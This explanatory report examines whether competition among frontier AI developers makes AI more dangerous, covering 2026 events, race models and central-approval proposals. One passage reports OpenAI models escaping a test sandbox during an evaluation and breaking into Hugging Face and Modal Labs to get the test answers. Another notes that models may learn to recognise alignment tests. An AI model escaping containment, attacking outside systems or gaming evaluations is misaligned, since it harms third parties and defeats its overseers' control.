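# Competition among frontier AI developers as a safety hazard, and proposals for central approval

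## Who the frontier developers are and what approval would mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet. Few companies can afford to do this, and those that can compete hard for customers, investors and staff. In 2026 some of their executives and researchers, along with some lawmakers, argued that this competition makes AI more dangerous, because a company that takes time over safety falls behind rivals that do not. One remedy under discussion is central approval, which would require a company to get permission from a single authority, or from evaluators that authority licenses, to train a model, use it internally or release it. Critics answer that established firms have long called competition dangerous in order to limit it, and that an approval rule would mostly protect the companies that already lead.

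### The developers and the gaps between them

The American frontier developers in late 2026 were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Nvidia often appears beside them at political events, but mainly as their chip supplier. The main Chinese developers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, are the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free, which has made the models popular but hard to earn money from. China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

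Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the American developers are a few months apart and the Chinese ones six to twelve months behind. The technology writer Alberto saw a wider gap among the American developers, judging in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. A more recent estimate from 80,000 Hours is six and a half months. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Developers also keep stronger models in-house, so the gap between the best models may differ from the published figures.

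It is unclear how much of that gap would survive an American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind now, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. The article calls this "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another rider to reduce wind resistance. A company that trails by a few months can train its model on the outputs of a better one (distillation), copy efficiency gains that others have already proved, and buy similar training material more cheaply. If this estimate is roughly right, slower American progress would also slow the Chinese companies to some extent. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, cites a similar gap to argue against slowing down, saying that every month counts when the lead is only six to nine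 months.

An approval rule would need a more precise definition of a frontier developer than "at or near the highest capability". Anthropic proposed one in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used in training) and also pass at least one of two financial thresholds: yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up that trained a very large model but stayed below both dollar thresholds would be exempt. Anthropic wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually wants to move to tests of capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time.

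### Four permissions that share one name

People who call for AI companies to need "approval" may have any of four permissions in mind.

| Permission | What it allows | Familiar parallel | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | A company may build frontier models at all | A banking licence | The safety of any particular model |
| Permission to train | The developer may start building a particular model | Planning permission for a house | How the finished model will behave, which nobody fully knows beforehand |
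| Permission for internal use | The developer's own staff and systems may run the finished model | A permit for test pilots to fly a prototype | The training that produced the model |
| Permission to release | Customers or the public may use the model | The certificate an airliner needs before it carries passengers | Whatever the developer does with the model before release |

The stages are separable in practice. In autumn 2026 Anthropic voluntarily took three separate steps: it postponed the start of training for its next model, held back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general releases, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported.

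Internal use is the least familiar of the four and may be the most important. Developers now use their models to write software and run research, including the research that leads to the next model. Using AI models to build their more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form humans play little or no part. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A model can therefore speed up AI development before any customer uses it. For this reason, ChinaTalk distinguishes longer release delays from pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A company that only delays release can keep improving its models internally at full speed.

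Amodei came to favor broader controls during the year. In June he compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspection before entering service, and he wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. By the end of November he wanted public agencies or licensed third parties to be able to block training as well as deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

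### Cartel, consolidation and regulatory capture

Opponents of such plans borrow terms from competition policy. A cartel is a group of separate firms that agree to limit output, price, quality or entry instead of competing. Four separately owned petrol stations in one town form a cartel if they agree on a price. Consolidation leaves rivals under fewer owners, through a merger or a single joint or state project. If one chain buys all four stations, it can set their prices without an agreement. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. For example, a town that lets its existing taxi drivers decide how many new taxi licences to issue will probably issue few.

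The distinction between a cartel and capture matters because the remedies differ. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* accuses Amodei of proposing a cartel, but much of its complaint is that costly rules would crush new companies while rich incumbents could bear them. That would be closer to capture, since it requires no agreement between firms. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, raised an objection closer to the strict meaning of a cartel. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported his objection that a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on how fast the technology should advance, under an antitrust waiver. Such a waiver is legal permission for competitors to discuss or agree on matters that competition law would otherwise forbid.

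### The events of 2026

The year's argument began with computer security, when Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news pushed the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

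The industry commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the government that same month used export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. It then restricted OpenAI's models as well, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The United States thus had a form of release permission, with few published rules, before Congress had legislated for one.

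On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the incident that did most to change the debate. Two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had escaped a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The models also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

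Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but people in the industry were alarmed that the agents had attacked outside targets without being told to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own model training. The incident also matters for the four permissions because OpenAI described the research system as an internal prototype that it never meant to release, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied to it.

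A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party's support. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure is an obstacle to slowing down, so the statement is good evidence that many insiders think so, but much weaker evidence that they favour an approval authority.

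On 4 August the White House then met privately with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how it would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept the resulting rulebook private.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his own judgement. He set out three steps:

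- Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

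His rivals Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to the lawyer Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

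President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto). The reaction in China was also hostile. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Trump gathered the companies again on 29 September, and this time they signed an accord. News reports called it both the "Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment", but these are the same document. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives the full title of the single page as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang.

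Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

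Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Amodei's description seems more accurate. The accord sets no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. It also contains none of the four permissions, because it gives nobody outside a company the power to refuse anything.

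Two more proposals appeared on 30 November, within hours of each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed that developers work out common standards, with limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Diario TI observed that the main difference is who decides, since Amodei's plan relies on the law and OpenAI's on an agreement between laboratories. Representative Greg Casar thought that neither a slowdown nor company blog posts were enough. That evening he repeated the call he shares with Senator Bernie Sanders for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

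The OpenAI proposal includes points from both sides of the disagreement. Altman and Brockman credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They also want shared standards so that companies do not fall behind for being more cautious, and they mention that OpenAI's own pause in September hurt its competitive position. Does competition among these few developers make their AI more dangerous? If it does, would a central authority with the power to approve their models make the AI safer, or mainly protect the developers from new rivals?

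## The case that competition makes frontier AI more dangerous

The argument is that competition makes frontier AI more dangerous even if no one is reckless or dishonest. Safety work takes time, developers benefit from being first, and most of the harm from a serious failure falls on people outside the company. Each developer therefore takes more risk than the developers would choose if they decided together. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

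Several researchers have modeled the argument mathematically. Rivalry can lower safety in all of their models, but having fewer rivals raises it in only some of them.

### Why careful companies might take risks

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, applied the argument to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A careful company has to check its data, test its system, study the system's likely effects on society, and be willing to delay or abandon it. This takes money and staff time that the company could have used to build a less restricted product sooner.

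The benefits of being first are less certain. The first company to market can win customers who would find it costly to switch later, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals. But companies that come later can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing. The "drafting" that helps Chinese developers keep up with American ones is one such advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late-mover advantages may outweigh first-mover ones. They say they are analyzing pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable, and they make no forecast.

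The step about harm is better supported. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot reward the safer company. An accident may also hurt people who never bought the product. And a company cannot pay more compensation than it can afford, so it has too little reason to worry about the largest disasters.

Even a monopolist would be tempted to impose risks on outsiders, but competition adds pressure to take more risk than the companies themselves would like. Suppose that six more months of testing would make a serious accident less likely. A monopolist would weigh that benefit against six months of lost sales. A company with a close rival might lose the market as well, and the public might get the rival's less tested model anyway. Reducing the number of developers could relieve this competitive pressure, but it would not reduce the temptation to impose risks on outsiders.

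Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. The argument therefore applies only where those outside incentives are weak, as they thought was the case for AI.

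At least two leaders of frontier developers have said they have the preferences the argument assumes. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, but they describe a collective action problem. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce their model of the problem.

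### The race model

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

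The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. A larger µ means that skill matters more. If µ is large, the teams usually differ widely in capability, so dropping some precautions seldom changes who wins, but it often does if µ is small.

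Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ.
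- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams start at complete safety (s = 1), each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.99, its higher chance of winning adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the added risk of disaster subtracts only about 0.005. Its rival has the same incentive, and both teams have reason to keep cutting until they reach s = 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of those wins are now disasters, so each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

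With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. If skill matters twice as much (µ = 2), two teams choose complete safety and the danger disappears. Halving the enmity between the two teams has the same effect.

Because the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. Halving the number of developers would therefore not reduce the danger if those that remained became twice as hostile, for instance because losing to a single dominant rival seemed worse than losing to one of several.

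A lone team would choose complete safety because it has nobody to beat, but this result depends partly on two generous assumptions: that any team willing to go slowly can achieve complete safety, and that the team itself would bear the full harm of a disaster. A real monopolist might not know how to make its AI safe, and most of the harm might fall on others.

### What rivals know about each other

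Armstrong and colleagues also compared the case above with two others and found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other.

If each team knows only its own capability, the least capable teams take the most risk. A team with capability x chooses safety x/k, where k = en − e + 1, up to a maximum of 1. If µ is below k, the probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k). Otherwise, it is kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

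If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake by setting its safety just more than Δ below the leader's. To make this unattractive, the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e, or stays at 1 if its lead is large enough. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.05 ahead chooses 0.05. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. For larger µ, it is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

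These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because a team then cannot tell whether it is weak enough to need to gamble or has a close rival to fend off. Of the other two cases, publishing everyone's capability is more dangerous between bitter rivals when skill matters a lot, but safer between milder rivals when it matters less.

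More teams can instead make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Taken literally, the model is an argument against publishing capability scores, such as benchmark results, because a score that shows two developers nearly tied would tempt both to cut corners. But this depends heavily on the model's rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, replaced that rule with one in which a lead only raises the chance of winning. They found that developers compete harder when public information shows they are close,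 and less hard when it shows they are far apart. The first effect is stronger only when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Otherwise, public information is often safer than private information.

The softer rule seems closer to today's AI market, where several developers keep large businesses without having the top-ranked model. It might become unrealistic if a small lead in recursive self-improvement turned into a permanent one. Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The more the losers' precautions mattered, the more dangerous the race became, partly because the losers tend to take the fewest precautions and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

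Benchmark scores also do not show a cautious developer whether its rivals have slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms decide when to stop advancing a technology that might destroy them both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of risk, but if the news travels slowly enough, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for models that companies keep in-house. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to keep both to a slower pace. These results favour inspection inside companies. They do not conflict with the warning from Armstrong and colleagues about knowledge of rivals' strength, because that warning concerns a race where everyone chooses once and nobody can respond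 to the others.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In the race model the teams cannot make agreements. Askell and colleagues asked what would make cooperation more likely, where cooperating means keeping safety work at an acceptable level and defecting means falling below it. A company that cooperates in this sense can still compete as hard as it likes on everything else. They identify five conditions that help:

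- **High trust:** each company thinks it likely that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** the companies do well if all of them are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses little if its rival turns out to be careless.
- **Low advantage:** a careless company gains little from a rival's care.
- **Shared downside:** the companies do badly if all of them are careless.

The conditions come from a calculation for two companies. Let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating. Call the company's payoff a if both cooperate, b if only the company does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d.

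Suppose the payoffs are a = 10, b = 0, c = 12 and d = 4. Each company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, since 12 is more than 10 and 4 is more than 0, even though both would prefer 10 each to 4 each. Now suppose a liability law takes 3 points from any careless company, so that c falls to 9 and d to 1. A company should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If some arrangement also protected a careful company from part of its loss, raising b from 0 to 0.5, a probability just over one in three would be enough. Law and trust can therefore partly substitute for each other.

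The number of companies matters only through its effect on the five conditions. Even two companies could meet none of them if they were close and hostile rivals. According to Askell and colleagues, close competitors are a particular problem because each has more to gain by not cooperating. Fewer companies might find it easier to monitor each other, but that would help only if the payoffs already made cooperation worthwhile or nearly so.

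The calculation also assumes that a company can tell whether its rival is cooperating, but safety work comes in degrees, and a company may neglect it without meaning to. On the other hand, considering only a single round of choices probably makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward care and punish carelessness.

Other industries have managed some cooperation of this kind. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally rate as more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the nuclear programme and impose real penalties, may explain the difference. If so, voluntary cooperation may work best when a public authority backs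 it, though that authority need not approve each product.

### Whether more firms mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the number of competitors more directly. It models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond the human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

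As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This result depends on the industry having a fixed pool of resources, so that a new firm takes a share of the existing money and computing power and adds none of its own. That assumption is reasonable when advanced chips or top researchers are scarce. It is less accurate when a new developer attracts investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI, and some of that money pays for safety research.

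The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AGI has a 60% chance of working, which would be worth 100 to the winner, and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 200, whether or not it took part. A firm deciding alone would not build it, since 60 − 80 = −20. But if a rival will build it anyway, with the same risk, the firm's expected payoff is −80 if it stays out and −50 if it joins with an even chance of being first, so it joins. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda giving the same explanation: "Because other firms are racing."

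This might explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI, and they could be sincere in both. Bueno de Mesquita also points out that firms may support regulation because common limits would reduce the pressure on all of them to sacrifice safety. That motive is consistent with the model, but the model can't be used to tell whether a particular executive has it.

In this model, having fewer firms is not always enough to make the race safe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because they have more to spend on precautions, but raises it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers. A cautious public project could make the race safer, even though it adds a competitor, because it would encourage private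 firms to be more careful. A firm that could credibly commit to a slower pace would have a similar effect on its rivals.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any developer loosens them past an unknown limit. A single developer is relatively careful, two rivals are the most reckless, and adding more rivals makes everyone more careful.

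The reason is that a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide the winner when there are many players. Its competitive benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This expression equals 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Players also care less about winning when their chance is small, but they lose just as much in a catastrophe. The result holds only if the value of winning is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. If winning were worth ten times that loss, five players would be more reckless than two under Polborn's formula.

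The two models differ because the 2025 version has no fixed pool of resources for newcomers to divide. Neither has been tested against data on AI companies, so it is hard to say which fits the industry better. In Polborn's version, going from five developers to two might make matters worse, even if going from two to one would help. It also matters which developers leave. The most reckless one alone determines how much caution the group can sustain, so removing a careful company would not help.

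### Four outcomes for two states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about two states developing superintelligence, which they define as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Most of the seven authors work in philosophy at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

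Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Four quantities affect the choice: how far one state is ahead, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the technology is, and how severe a catastrophe would be. Severity is measured against the value of a safe win, so a severity of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. These quantities determine which of four outcomes occurs. The table gives the severity at which each one occurs, calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in its notation).

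| Outcome | What the states do | Cost of catastrophe if they are level | Cost of catastrophe if one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to pause; otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

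The table shows that self-interest alone can lead two states to pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. Critics of a moratorium often assume instead that states are always in the situation in the first row. A pause makes sense at a lower level of expected harm if the prize for winning is smaller or there is more uncertainty about the technology.

A wider gap between the states can make a pause easier or harder to reach. When the cost is 5, a clear lead means both states pause without having to trust each other. When the cost is 2, evenly matched states can keep to a pause if they trust each other, but a clear lead rules this out because the weaker state races to catch up while the leader waits. Holding a rival back would therefore not necessarily make a pause easier to reach.

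The most important assumption is that a pause makes the technology completely safe. One of the two states still wins after a joint pause, so they lose little by pausing. If a pause made the technology only modestly safer, it would be much less attractive. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, which leaves out elections and competition between companies inside the country. Roussel and colleagues expect a joint pause to be harder with more than two players, but they did not model that case. Their evidence that a pause is becoming more likely is mainly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, which show growing concern but are little evidence of how a government would weigh a catastrophe against falling behind a rival.

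*Cooperating against Catastrophe* applies similar reasoning to two companies that can keep adjusting their speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading model gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is moderate, they may settle into either racing or a slower pace. If it is high, the slower pace is still an equilibrium, even without government enforcement, but racing is not. In the Chicago model, by contrast, firms can keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. The results differ largely because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see each other's progress and respond, so each can expect its rival to slow down if it does and to race if it speeds up.

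## The case for central approval of a few developers

Most supporters of central approval accept that frontier developers want to be more careful but doubt that they can do so on their own. A company that slows down by itself loses ground to its rivals, and nobody can enforce a promise to slow down together. Supporters therefore conclude that a rule must bind every developer. This reasoning supports a binding rule more strongly than approval of individual models, and it gives little reason to limit the number of developers.

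### From a dangerous race to a binding rule

Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's costly pause in September to show how hard it is for a company to decide to pause without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

Voluntary policies sometimes include an exception for this reason. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that each laboratory work out how fast it could safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless that would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception seems reasonable for any one laboratory, but if two laboratories each think they can show that the other is less cautious, neither has to slow down. Anthropic went further and dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough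 assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

Still, restraint by one company may do more than change who leads. Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is his own observation, and a company probably gives up less by adopting a practice that helps with hiring than by giving up a lead. ChinaTalk also concludes, partly because of drafting, that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. But drafting mainly protects a leader from followers that depend on it, so it would probably not help Anthropic much against OpenAI.

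The claim that developers cannot enforce promises to each other has more support. The White House accord sets no penalties, and a company that secretly broke an agreement could gain a lead before anyone noticed. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators partly to detect such violations. A team from a group such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

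Embedded evaluators could also weaken the case for a law. If they let companies see each other's progress, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, inspection might be enough to make voluntary pacing work. In September Amodei urged companies to set standards together without waiting for legislation. By the end of November he thought only a law would secure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

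Even a law binds only the companies in its jurisdiction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability appears within a jurisdiction, which may be one country or many. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be before the United States could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

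### From a binding rule to approval

A rule can bind every developer without requiring them to get approval first. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Liability law makes careless companies pay for harm they have caused. Supporters of central approval need two further premises to explain why such rules are not enough.

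One premise is that payment after a catastrophe would come too late. An October article in Common Dreams argues this from company law. Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. Insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but no fund could pay for an existential catastrophe, so the article concludes that only regulation before the event would work. This is a strong argument for prevention, though it applies only to the very largest harms.

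There is weaker evidence for the other premise, that somebody can recognise a dangerous model in time. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. An authority could still refuse a model that failed, but a pass would be weaker evidence that the model was safe. It would then matter a great deal who had to prove what, and the proposals differ sharply on this.

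### Early proposals

Calls for approval became prominent in 2023. That May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an independent oversight body. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, was milder, requiring registration for models above 10^26 FLOP, according to Keep the Future Human, which proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25.

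Anthropic thought it was too early for binding rules. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company instead supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Developers were meanwhile trying out a voluntary form of approval. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards are not ready. For example, a developer whose model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure customers could not easily get that help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published such policies by then. The primer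 presents these commitments partly as prototypes for regulation, and the proposals of November 2026 use the same structure.

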